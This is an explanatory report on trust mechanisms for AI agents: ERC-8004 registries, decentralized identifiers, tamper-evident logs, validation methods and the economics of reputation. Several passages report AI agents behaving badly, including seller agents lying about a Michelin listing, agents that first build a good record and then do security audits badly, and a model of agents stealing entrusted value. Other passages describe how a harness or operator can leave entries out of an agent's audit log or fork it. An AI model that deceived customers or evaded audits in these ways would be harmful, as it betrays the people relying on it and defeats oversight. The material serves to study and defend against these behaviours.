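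| Validation | Validator, agent, hash of the request, result, hash of the response, tag, time of last update | Links to the request and the evidence | The work itself and the evidence |

Under this arrangement, a payment contract could reject any agent whose average is below 80, but it couldn't read the customer's report explaining that the 40 was for a late delivery. The reports are also the part most likely to disappear. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) warns that web links stop working or start leading to something else. Readers could use the hash in the event to detect that a report had changed, but not to recover a lost report.

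The August 2025 draft kept all ratings off-chain. The authors reasoned that people would always combine many ratings before deciding whom to trust, and that this was hard to do on-chain. Other developers objected that contracts would then have nothing to act on. One wanted a contract to hold a customer's payment and release it automatically once an agreed checker approved the work. The next version put the score into contract storage.

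### Why there is no official score

The reputation registry's `getSummary` function returns the number of ratings and their average. The caller must list the raters to include and can also filter by tag, so two callers can get different averages for the same agent. Suppose three customers have rated the translation agent: a pump maker gave it 95, a toolmaker 90 and a ladder company 40. A buyer who lists all three gets an average of 75. A buyer who has never heard of the ladder company and leaves it out gets 92.5.

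The autumn 2025 version made the list of raters optional and warned that an unfiltered average was open to spam. The specification now requires at least one rater on the list, according to Docs.rs' *erc8004*, the documentation of a programming library for the registries. The result is a plain average, so a rating for a $2 menu counts as much as one for a $20,000 contract, because the registry doesn't store the size of the job. Without the tag filter, the function can average a score of 87 with a response time of 560 milliseconds and return 323.5, which is meaningless.

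The registry deliberately omits an official score. After the draft appeared, one commenter on the forum warned that a single score would encourage monopolies. Another argued that trust is always one party's trust in another and depends on the job. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services to develop that would use the raw ratings, including services that rate the raters.

Quicknode runs one such service, a website for browsing registered agents. It counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with a tag on its own list of score-like tags. It gives less weight to raters whose addresses have little history and considers how many different addresses have left ratings. If raters often withdraw their ratings of an agent, its reliability score goes down. Another website could make different choices and show a different number for the same agent.

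This helps the boiler firm only if it already knows some raters. A trade association could publish a list of its members' addresses, and the average rating from those firms would be informative. Without such a list, the firm has to work out whether to trust the raters, which is the same problem it started with, now for more parties. It could also use Quicknode's number, but it would then be relying on Quicknode's judgment. Even a well-chosen list can be hard for contracts to use, since ChaosChain warns that the calculation may exceed the gas limit for popular agents.

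### Who may leave a rating

In the current version, any address can rate an agent except its owner and the addresses that the owner has authorised. In the first draft, the customer had to be a registered agent, and the translation agent had to authorise the customer to leave feedback when it accepted the job.

Developers who built a test version of the draft wanted the translation agent to be able to revoke this permission, for example after granting it by mistake or getting into a dispute with the customer. De Rossi and colleagues replied that they had left this out on purpose, because an agent would have a reason to revoke permission after every negative rating.

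The autumn 2025 version no longer required customers to register, but they still needed permission, now in the form of a signed authorization that identified the customer and set an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings. This requirement had been removed by January 2026. The clearest argument for removing it came from a commenter in the thread on De Rossi and colleagues' proposal, who wrote that the authorization inhibited feedback without solving the problem of fake identities and spam. The autumn version had already acknowledged that permission only partly reduced spam and that fake customers could still inflate an agent's rating.

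The commenter is right about fake praise, because if the translation agent's operator controls fifty addresses, it can sign fifty slips as easily as one. But the slip did make it harder for strangers to attack the agent's record. A rival translation company had to get a slip first, which normally meant becoming a customer. Now it can give number 41207 a zero without buying anything, paying only for gas.

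Removing the slip also took away the rated agent's power to block feedback, which it probably should never have had. The translation agent could have refused slips to customers who looked likely to complain, or neglected to sign them. Now customers don't need anyone's consent to post a complaint, and monitoring services don't need it to publish measurements, such as how often the agent's server is down.

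The change works well for buyers who choose which raters to count, because a rival's zero affects them only if they chose that rival. It is worse for anyone who looks at the raw ratings. An optional slip showing that the agent had accepted a job from the customer might have been a better compromise. Proof of payment now partly does this, but it is optional and weak, because an operator can pay itself from a second address and lose only the transaction fee.

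The ban on rating one's own agent is weak for the same reason. The contract only compares addresses, and it has no way to link a second address to the same operator.

### The validation registry

The validation registry is meant for cases where the customer can't judge the work. The boiler firm, for example, might not have anyone who reads English well enough to spot "open the valve" where it should say "close the valve". The translation agent's owner, or an address the owner has authorised, calls `validationRequest` with the validator's address, a link to the work and a hash of it. The validator calls `validationResponse` with a result from 0 to 100, where 0 usually means failed and 100 passed, and can add a link to its evidence. It can respond more than once, for example with a provisional result and then a final one.

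The registry is an interface, and a separate validator does the checking. The validator could be a person, a group that runs the job again, or a contract that checks a cryptographic proof. The registry doesn't pay validators or penalize wrong answers, and leaves both to whoever sets up the validation service. The agent chooses its own validator, so a result of 100 is only as reliable as that validator.

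In spring 2026 the registry wasn't yet in use on a main network, a blockchain where the money is real. In April, Quicknode listed it only on test networks and explained that the working group was still finalising how to handle evidence from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues, whose data run to 13 May 2026, did not find it on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base and describe its deployment as pending. Some developers have built validators for it on test networks. Without it, the ratings are the only part of ERC-8004 on a main network that gives any information about the quality of an agent's work.

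### Decentralized identifiers and credentials

An agent can also have a portable identity without ERC-8004. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a standard for decentralized identifiers (DIDs) in 2022. A DID is a string, such as `did:web:translator.example`, that leads to a short document containing the owner's public keys and, often, the addresses of its services. The part right after `did:`, here `web`, is the method, which determines where to find the document.

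Some methods don't need a blockchain. With `did:web`, the document is a file on a website, so whoever takes over the domain also takes over the identity. With `did:key`, the identifier contains the public key itself, so there is nothing to look up, but the owner can't replace a stolen key without getting a new identifier. With `did:ethr`, the identifier is based on an Ethereum address, and a contract records any changes to its keys. Using a blockchain avoids both problems, but the owner pays a fee for each change, and the record of changes is public.

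DIDs are often used with verifiable credentials, another W3C standard, whose version 2.0 dates from 2025. A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about somebody. For example, a translators' association could certify that the translation company passed its test for technical German. The company can show this credential to any customer, whereas an OAuth access token usually works at one service for a few minutes. The boiler firm looks up the association's public key, checks the signature, and asks the translation agent to sign a fresh random number to prove that the credential belongs to it. The association doesn't have to be online or learn who the customer is. The firm still has to decide whether to trust the association, as it does with federation.

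A developer asked for DIDs to have a formal place in the identity registry. De Rossi and colleagues decided not to store them on-chain, both to save gas and because they needed identifiers that contracts could look up themselves. This rules out `did:web`, since a contract can't fetch a file from a website. An agent can still list a DID in its registration file, where people and ordinary programs can use it.

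Credentials work less well for negative ratings, because the holder decides which ones to show. A translation company with forty good references and ten terrible ones would show only the good ones. In the reputation registry, all fifty are public, and the company can reply to the bad ones but can't hide them. This is the best argument for putting ratings, as opposed to identities, in a public register.

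Ratings are public, and each one shows the rater's address. A competitor who worked out which address belonged to the boiler firm could see when it was having manuals translated. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* describes this as a problem for companies whose choice of agents reveals their strategy. It proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that its score is above some threshold without publishing the records behind it.

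### What registration proves

Registration proves that someone with an address's private key created the entry. Each later change proves that the owner, or an address the owner authorised, approved it. If the registration file is on the translation company's website and points back to token 41207, a buyer also learns that whoever controls the website accepts the token as its own.

Registration doesn't show who is behind an entry. The contract requires no name, company number or country, and a newly created address works as well as one with years of history. De Rossi and colleagues concede in their autumn text that the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. An entry may not correspond to any agent. One forum commenter argued that ERC-8004 is a register of service addresses, since nothing in it defines what an agent is or checks that one exists.

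The registry doesn't identify the software either. Another commenter pointed out that an agent's signed identity doesn't include its language model. De Rossi and colleagues replied that a validator should check the model if it matters, and that relying on reputation is fine otherwise. But the translation company can switch to a cheaper model and keep number 41207 and all its ratings, so new customers would see an average rating based on the old model's work.

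The boiler firm would therefore still need another way to find out who is liable, such as a certificate for the company's website, a credential from the trade association or an ordinary contract. If the manual leaks and the firm has only the registry entry, it knows only that the responsible party is whoever holds the key to a 20-byte address.

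## What can an unalterable log prove about an agent?

A registry entry leads to a key, and the ratings attached to it are other customers' opinions. After a bad job, the boiler firm would rather see a record of what the translation agent did. The translation company might log every job, including which model did the work and whether a person checked the result. But if the manual contains a dangerous mistake, the company has a motive to rewrite the log before showing it to anyone.

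A company can make a log on its own computer tamper-evident, meaning that other people would notice a change, but nobody can make it unalterable.

### How hashes expose a changed entry

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, as in a blockchain. A chain alone gives little protection against tampering by its keeper. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety log for AI systems in biology, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so the keeper can cut off the end without leaving a trace. The keeper can also rewrite the log from any point and recalculate all the later hashes. To rule out both, the keeper has to put the latest hash somewhere it doesn't control.

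A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The company can then prove that one entry is in the log without showing the others. In a toy version with four jobs, each entry is the job number followed by the price, and the hash is the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Job | Price | Entry | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101, pump manual | $20 | 10120 | 32 |
| 102, drill manual | $35 | 10235 | 50 |
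| 103, boiler manual | $20 | 10320 | 38 |
| 104, ladder manual | $50 | 10450 | 71 |

The company joins 32 and 50 into 3250, which has the hash 49. It joins 38 and 71 into 3871, which has the hash 88. Finally, it joins 49 and 88 into 4988, which has the hash 41, and publishes 41 as the root.

Later the boiler firm asks for proof that its job is in the log. The company sends the entry and two more numbers, 71 and 49, and the firm does the rest:

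1. The entry 10320 has the hash 38.
2. 38 joined with 71 is 3871, which has the hash 88.
3. 49 joined with 88 is 4988, which has the hash 41.

The result matches the published root. If the company had changed the price to $90, the entry would have been 10390 and the firm would have calculated 57 instead. The firm learns nothing about the other customers except two hashes.

The toy hash is easy to cheat, since job 104 at $17 also gives 38. With SHA-256, nobody can find such a match. Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to each proof. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do on a computer, cites a proof size of 3 kilobytes for 80 million events.

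*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. Adding Merkle trees caught them all. Neither method caught a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows different people different versions. Each version is valid on its own, and only comparing the log with a Merkle root published on a blockchain revealed the fork.

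The operator can still rewrite anything it hasn't published yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a root for every 100 actions, so if an agent acts once per second, 100 seconds pass between roots.

### Unchanged, dated, true and complete

Suppose the translation company publishes its root on Ethereum. The boiler firm can be sure that nobody has changed entry 103 since then and that the entry existed by the time of that block, but not when the company wrote it. If the company writes an entry on Friday but dates it Monday, the blockchain shows that the entry existed by Friday but doesn't correct the false date.

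The firm also wants to know whether the entry is true and whether any entries are missing, and the blockchain guarantees neither.

For example, the company could add "a person checked the safety warnings" to entry 103 when nobody had. The signature would be valid and the proof would still lead to 41. Zhu, Li and colleagues are enthusiastic about blockchains for agents, but they accept in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) that a blockchain can't determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or the information it retrieved is true.

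*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a false approval. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under an employee's name, but the server that issues the firm's approvals has no approval for it. The log entry therefore shows only that the chat window recorded a click. It isn't an approval under the firm's policy, and it can't show what the employee understood.

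Missing entries are harder to deal with. In the same case, the agent's signed log is intact and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, recorded four. The log alone would not reveal the fourth email. The agent may have sent it outside its usual path, someone may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Zhao proves that better cryptography can't fix this. Two versions of March could have identical logs even if, in one of them, the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out. An auditor who reads only the agent's log has to reach the same verdict in both, so the auditor can never confirm that every email was approved. A single unapproved email is enough to disprove the claim if the list of approvals is complete. The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and that the agent's operator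 can't tamper with it. A mail gateway run by another team in the same firm might not meet that assumption in a real dispute.

*Hearsay* (2026) supports this with an experiment on the harness, the ordinary software around a model that carries out its tool calls and usually keeps the log. A separate program between the harness and the model recorded every request and reply in a ledger the harness couldn't reach. A script then compared the two records to find what the harness had left out or made up. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and inventions, while comparison with the outside ledger caught all 28. The chain failed because the log was already wrong when it was hashed.

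People given only the ledger did no better at answering questions about the run, so the automatic comparison was needed. Most of what they cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, which shows that the agent made a statement but not that it was true.

The files behind the hashes can also disappear, like the reports behind on-chain ratings. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the company loses or deletes its entries, the root proves only that a log existed. Data-protection law sometimes requires a company to delete them. The boiler firm can protect itself by keeping its own copy of entry 103, along with the numbers 71 and 49.

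A company can also change an agent's model without the log showing it, because it can keep signing entries with the same key. A participant in the forum thread on De Rossi and colleagues' proposal argued that identity is no substitute for evidence of what code ran. Bindschaedler and colleagues record a hash of the agent's software and tools with every action, which would help an honest operator find out when something changed, but a dishonest one could run the new software and log the old hash.

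### Logs that don't need a blockchain

Certificate Transparency, the best-known public logging system of this kind, doesn't use a blockchain. It records website certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees, where a website's owner can look for certificates it never requested, such as one that a careless or hacked issuer gave to an impostor. Anyone who saved an old root can also check a proof that the current log contains all the earlier entries in the same order, which shows that the log keeper hasn't changed them. According to *Right to History*, this system protects billions of certificates.

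The IETF's SCITT group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is extending the idea to signed statements of any kind. The translation company would send its signed entry to a log service and get back a receipt proving that the entry is in the log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes using SCITT for agents' records. Where a single service might be compromised, it proposes registering each record with several and checking that the logs agree.

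The two companies could also manage without a log keeper by each signing the same short receipt on delivery, with the price and the hashes of the German and English texts, and keeping a copy. Neither could alter the receipt afterwards without the other's signature. This is nearly free and would settle most disputes about a $20 job. It doesn't help if one side refuses to sign, and two companies working together could sign receipts for jobs that never took place or backdate real ones.

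*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which only the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt, and a public log stores it. The agent's owner can verify every receipt the log returns but can't tell whether the log's operator has withheld any. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that no single operator can hide it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options with a public blockchain. Their main question is whom the two sides have to trust:

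| Where the latest hash goes | Whom both sides must trust | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that can't be overwritten, kept by the operator | The operator | Checks inside one company |
| A timestamping service | The service | Partners who have agreed on it |
| A transparency log | The log keeper | Partners who have agreed on it |
| A public blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Parties with no log keeper they both accept |

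They conclude that a public chain is worth using only in the last case. That seems right, and the boiler firm is in that case if the translation company is in a country where the firm doesn't know any institutions. But even two strangers may not need a blockchain, because they may both accept an established public timestamping service like the one *Hearsay* uses for its ledger. If they do use a blockchain, they still have to agree on which contract and address belong to the translation company, and someone still has to keep the files. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against any of the alternatives.

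### What logging costs

Keeping such a log takes little time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, recording an action took a median of 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for plain text logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per action. About one action in a hundred took much longer, up to 30 thousandths of a second, because the program was preparing the blockchain transaction. Most of the workload was simulated, though the pattern was similar on 38 actions from real coding agents.

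Publishing one root used about 92,000 units of gas on a test network. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that the blockchain fees for 100,000 actions, with one root published for every 100, would be $2.30 on a cheap chain built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The Ethereum figure assumes a gas price of 30 billionths of an ether per unit. At the one billionth used in the earlier examples, it would be about $230.

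Their log was also easier to search than a plain log, because it records the tool, the rule that applied and the person who approved each action in separate fields. When the researchers looked for one particular safety check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of a real incident might gain less.

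Other systems from 2026 have similar reported speeds. *AuditWeave* (2026), a library for logging AI-assisted work, handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. Each event takes 22 millionths of a second, which is 93 times as long as recording without protection, but a call to a language model takes thousands of times longer. A Merkle-tree system for small devices, described in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), processes more than 130,000 entries per second and needs less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. These measurements come from different machines and tasks, so they don't show which system is fastest. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines whether a record of a policy decision survives a crash after the system has confirmed it, which a hash can't ensure. Getting someone independent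 to keep the second record is harder than making the log fast enough.

### Following a job through several companies

In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a travel agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-refundable business-class ticket. Even if each company has a good log, the user may not be able to tell which agent made the mistake.

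Under one proposal, each party would keep its own records and pass along a shared identifier that links them. The records would cover what the user asked for, what each agent did, who delegated authority to whom, and how permissions changed. For example, an airline would record a booking itself, so the travel agency couldn't make up that record. An OAuth token could carry the identifier.

Because companies could use the shared identifier to connect a person's activities, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. They would also let public logs store only a hash of a conversation, though even that reveals that a conversation took place. They concede that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or companies that all collude.

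The draft has no formal standing. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session aimed at forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, but a session took place at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of proposed solutions and set aside time for use cases, including cloud services for large companies, and 30 minutes for an open discussion of what a working group should cover.

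### Checking the work itself

Even a complete and accurate log shows only that the translation agent delivered a certain text. Somebody has to check the work before the boiler firm can know whether the translation is good. The validation registry of De Rossi and colleagues doesn't prescribe a method for checking.

One way to check a result is to run the job again. Each rerun takes about as much computation as the original, so three validators who all rerun the job bring the total to four times the original. AgentChain, a system a developer described in the forum thread on De Rossi and colleagues' proposal, avoids most of that computation by rerunning only disputed jobs. The customer deposits the payment with a contract, and the worker locks up money as a guarantee and submits a result. Anyone can dispute the result for a limited time. If someone does, the two sides split the computation into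 eight parts, find the first part where they disagree, and split that one again. After 11 rounds, a computation of 4 billion steps is narrowed to a single step, which a contract can check. The winner gets the money the loser locked up.

This works only if somebody checks the results. A checker has to redo the work to find out whether there is anything to dispute, and earns nothing if the result was correct, so checking is unprofitable when cheating is rare.

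Language models are also harder to check by rerunning, because they normally choose words partly at random and different chips can round numbers differently. An honest rerun could give "shut the valve" instead of "close the valve". The validators have to either fix the model, its random choices and the way it rounds, or judge whether two texts are close enough, which is a matter of opinion. Getting the same text shows that the agreed program produced it, but not that the text is correct, because a model that mistranslates a safety warning will mistranslate it again under the same settings.

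Secure hardware requires much less extra computation. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, hash the program, and sign the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. This is called attestation. A customer can compare the hash with that of the published software, which reveals a swapped model if the model runs in the protected area and the hash covers it. In 2024 the company Phala Network measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on an Nvidia H100 chip in this mode.

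The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's security. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running an agent's recorder on such hardware so that the operator couldn't secretly switch it off, but they warn that a stolen signing key or a leak from the protected area would remain a risk. Kasselman and colleagues list hardware evidence among the checks a platform might make before issuing an agent's credential, but don't require it.

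Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference don't depend on special hardware. The translation company first publishes a kind of hash of its model. With each translation, it supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced this output from this input, which the customer can check without seeing the model. Making the proof takes far more computing than the translation. The research system zkLLM, published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems are faster, but many current models are much larger. Paying for a proof on a $20 manual would make little sense. The proof covers only the model's calculation, so the customer would have to compare the delivered text with the proven output to see whether an employee had changed it afterwards.

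None of these methods shows the boiler firm whether the English manual is correct. Checking that takes a person or another model that understands both languages, and this validator could make a mistake or sell a false judgment. In the validation registry, the validator is a single address. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, treats this as a weakness because that one party could take a bribe or collude with the agent it is checking.

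The draft lets a group of validators replace the single address. The customer sets how many validators to select, how many must answer and by when, and how many different operators they must come from. According to *ERC-8004 Validation Network Interface*, an earlier version of the text, a group with too few operators must refuse the job. The group combines the answers and writes one result to the existing registry. In the discussion of *ERC-8294*, one commenter stresses the value of keeping every validator's answer in a file, so that a customer can recount the votes and see who disagreed.

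Pocket Network Foundation (2026) announced on 23 June that Ethereum's editors were reviewing the ERC-8294 draft, which its staff helped to write. *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026) reports that the draft leaves open how a group chooses its validators, what it pays them and whether it punishes wrong answers. Those choices will probably matter more than the interface. The rule about different operators also works only if the group can tell whether two operators are different. Even then, five honest operators who check the translation with the same model may all miss the same error.

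A customer can check a validator's past results for warning signs. Quicknode suggests being wary of validators who give every agent between 95 and 100, and of a "safety" score with no published description of the test. If the validator actually tested how cheaply the agent works, the boiler firm couldn't learn anything about its valve from a 98 for safety.

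## When do reputation scores guide choice and deter cheating?

Suppose for now that every rating of the translation agent comes from a real customer who judged the work correctly. These ratings help the boiler firm choose between translators as long as past jobs resemble the next one. They also give the translator a reason to behave well, because customers avoid agents with bad records. But they deter cheating only if an agent would lose more in future business than it gains by cheating, and an agent that can come back under a new name may lose very little.

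### Do agents use a record well?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents in three games in which each player can profit by exploiting a partner, although everyone does better if all cooperate. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, sharing a resource, and investing money with another agent. In one version, agents kept a written opinion of everyone they met, with a score from −1 to 1. They could pass these opinions on as gossip and decide whom to deal with again. Agents kept cooperating under this system, while cooperation broke down without it. Agents with good reputations also formed groups that shut out the exploiters.

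The agents also gained the freedom to drop a partner, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores contributed on their own. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation.

The results in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of getting language models to cooperate, are less encouraging. Giving agents information about a partner's past conduct was significantly less effective than having the same agents play each other repeatedly. More detailed histories did slightly worse than simple ones. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history.

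The translation agent's good record might therefore have little effect if the purchasing agent's model weighs it without a fixed rule. A rule in ordinary code, such as rejecting any agent with an average rating below 80, would at least use the ratings consistently. The advantage of repeated play also suggests that a firm that orders a manual every month should rely more on its own results than on strangers' ratings.

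Ratings also help only if the buyer compares sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market at Microsoft where buying agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with selling agents and pay. The buying agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, and it took the third offer 13% of the time. In a market like this, a fast translator would get the job over a better but slower one. The purchasing agent's operator could prevent this by having ordinary code collect several offers, with their ratings, before the model sees any of them.

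Giving buying agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Some sellers in the experiment lied in their descriptions. One restaurant invented a Michelin guide listing, and another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these claims, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to the sellers that lied. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The simulated market had no rating history, so a buying agent had only the seller's word. With a public registry, the buying agent could at least check whether a seller claiming 50,000 customers has more than a handful of ratings.

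### Good at one task, trusted for another

A translator with an average score of 95 for restaurant menus may be a poor choice for a boiler manual. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) measured how much a buyer gains by keeping a separate score for each skill. They used published results for 14 agents on the same 168 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome.

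Always picking the agent with the best overall average gave a mean score of 0.743 out of 1, and picking the best agent for each app gave 0.784. Knowing the best agent for each task would have given 0.933. The best agent varied by app: one based on GPT-4 Turbo was best at phone tasks and one based on GPT-4o at payments. The gain of 0.041 from picking by app is small and probably slightly overstated, because Xia and Wang used the same results to pick the best agents and to score them. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was 0.010. Xia and Wang expect larger gains in markets with more specialised agents.

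Separate scores have a practical problem, which is that an agent may have only a few results for any one skill. A common remedy is to borrow evidence from a related skill at a reduced weight:

score = (n₁ × s₁ + w × n₂ × s₂) / (n₁ + w × n₂)

Here n₁ and s₁ are the number of attempts and the success rate at the task, n₂ and s₂ are the same for the related task, and w is the weight. Suppose w is 0.1 and agent A has succeeded in one of two phone tasks and in all of 20 note-taking tasks. Its score for phone tasks is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.75. Agent B has never tried a phone task and has done one note-taking task correctly. Its score is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so a buyer who uses the formula sends the phone task to agent B.

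Xia and Wang added an attacker like agent B to the AppWorld data. The formula sent phone tasks to it, and the shortfall in skill compared with the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a 0-to-1 scale. Counting fewer of the attacker's note-taking tasks didn't help, because their number cancels out of the formula when the attacker has tried no phone tasks. Borrowing nothing for an agent that had never tried the task itself did work. An attacker could get around this rule by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 successful note-taking tasks to win, and after two failures 64 were not enough.

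The study covers only tasks that a program can check, and Xia and Wang explicitly exclude translation, where the evidence is a customer's opinion. The boiler firm can still follow the same rule by using the `getSummary` function to count only ratings tagged for technical manuals. It would have fewer ratings to go on, but good ratings for menus wouldn't count as evidence of skill with manuals.

An agent can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated 100 agents working in five fields. The dishonest agents first wrote good code, then moved to checking code for security flaws and did it badly. When buyers chose at random, 22% of attacks succeeded. This rose to 38% when buyers used one overall reputation score. Separate scores for each field brought it back to 22%, about the same as choosing at random.

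The system that Zhang and colleagues propose reduced it to 3%. It limits how much reputation carries over between fields and destroys an agent's security deposit once there is proof of fraud. But it wrongly flagged 55% of honest agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs tuning and that real use would require appeals.

### What a cheat gives up

Whitewashing is easy on a blockchain, where a new address is free and registering it costs 54 cents at the example prices used earlier. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free and people treat newcomers as well as established members, nobody has a reason to keep a good name. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers are treated worse until they have a record, because a cheat who comes back under a new name then faces that treatment again.

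The dues apply to honest newcomers too, and Friedman and Resnick proved that under broad conditions no other arrangement does much better. They considered two ways to avoid the dues. An entry fee would make new names expensive, but it would keep out people who can't afford it. Alternatively, a trusted body could give each person one name that can't be replaced, with cryptography preventing that body from learning who has which name.

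An example shows how much the dues deter. Suppose the translation agent earns its operator a profit of $10 a week, and the operator values money 2% less for each week of delay, because a better competitor may take the business. This week's profit is worth $10 today, next week's $9.80, and so on. All future profits together are worth $500. If the agent cheats and gets caught, it needs ten weeks without income to rebuild a record under a new name. It loses

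10 + 9.80 + 9.60 + … + 8.34 ≈ $91.

The agent's future business is worth $500, but the operator keeps $409 of that under a new name, so any theft worth more than $91 is profitable. If a competitor offers $100 for the unpublished boiler manual, the operator gains about $9 by selling it.

Now suppose the agent also has to lock up $200, its stake, which it forfeits if it cheats (this is called slashing). The loss rises to $291, and the competitor's $100 is no longer tempting. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

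| Situation | What the agent loses by cheating |
|---|---|
| Ten weeks to rebuild | $91 |
| Two weeks to rebuild | $20 |
| Ten weeks, but customers trace only half of all thefts | $46 on average |
| Ten weeks and a $200 stake | $291 |
| No possibility of returning | $500 |

The third row matters for the boiler firm because a leaked manual may turn up at a competitor without anybody knowing who leaked it. If no customer traces the theft to the agent, the agent's reputation won't suffer.

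### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

In the example, the agent's income stays the same however good its record is. In practice, a better record brings more and larger jobs, which gives the agent more future income to lose but also more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off. The model describes an agent's reputation by its average score and its maturity, the amount of evidence behind that score. Together these determine the volume, the value that customers entrust to the agent in each period.

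In each period the agent either works honestly or steals. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the volume and also decides how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now but improves its score later. If it steals, it takes a large part of the volume, pays a cost to restart and continues with a much worse reputation. It cheats when the theft plus its later income as a newcomer is worth more than staying honest. In the simplest case, where each job changes the reputation very little, the condition is

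θ × v − R > f × v / (1 − β)

v is the volume, θ is the share of it that the agent can steal, and f is the fee. β is the value today of one dollar in the next period, so a patient agent has a β close to 1. R is the cost of restarting minus what the agent will earn as a newcomer. The right-hand side is the value of all the fees the agent would earn by staying honest.

Gatta and colleagues use a theft share of 70%, a fee of 6% and, in some of their calculations, a β of 0.9. All future fees together are then worth ten times the current fee, or 60% of the volume. If the largest possible volume is $1,000 per period, their restart cost is $50 and R is about $45.

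An agent that handles $300 could steal $210 but would give up $180 in fees and $45 for the restart, so it stays honest. An agent that handles $600 could steal $420 and would give up $360 and $45, so it cheats. Cheating becomes profitable above about $450. The agent that cheats also has the better record, so customers who look for a long history of good work would choose it.

The result depends heavily on how patient the agent is. With a β of 0.95, future fees are worth 120% of the volume, more than the agent can steal, and a better reputation makes it more honest. An agent whose operator expects to close the business soon is much closer to the first case. Gatta and colleagues link patience to how often customers arrive, so a busy agent has more reason to stay honest than one that gets a job a month.

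In this example, a stake equal to 10% of the volume makes stealing unprofitable. If the agent that handles $600 steals, it keeps $360 after losing its $60 stake. If locking up the stake costs 3% per period, the future fees it would give up are worth $342, so stealing gains $18, less than the $45 restart cost. Stealing is also unprofitable at $1,000.

The stake also has drawbacks, and Gatta and colleagues prove several of them:

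- If the locked money could earn a lot elsewhere, a larger stake can make cheating more attractive to the busiest agents, since it reduces the profit from honest work. In the simplest case this doesn't turn any honest agent into a cheat, as long as honest work stays profitable.
- An honest agent puts less effort into quality when the stake is larger. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.
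- Effort also falls as the agent's score rises, because a further improvement brings in less new business. It rises with maturity.

Their model also shows that a cheat who has to start again under a new name has less reason to cheat than one who can carry on under the old name with a lower score. Whitewashing may not even be necessary if the old record is long enough. An agent with 500 ratings that average 90 still has an average of 89.8 after one customer gives it a zero for stealing. Because a plain average like the one from `getSummary` barely penalizes a long-established agent for a serious offense, buyers would do better to look for the worst ratings as well.

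All of this is theory, with no data from real markets. The model covers a single agent that calculates perfectly, and every theft in it damages the thief's reputation. If customers sometimes fail to notice a theft, cheating is more profitable than the model predicts.

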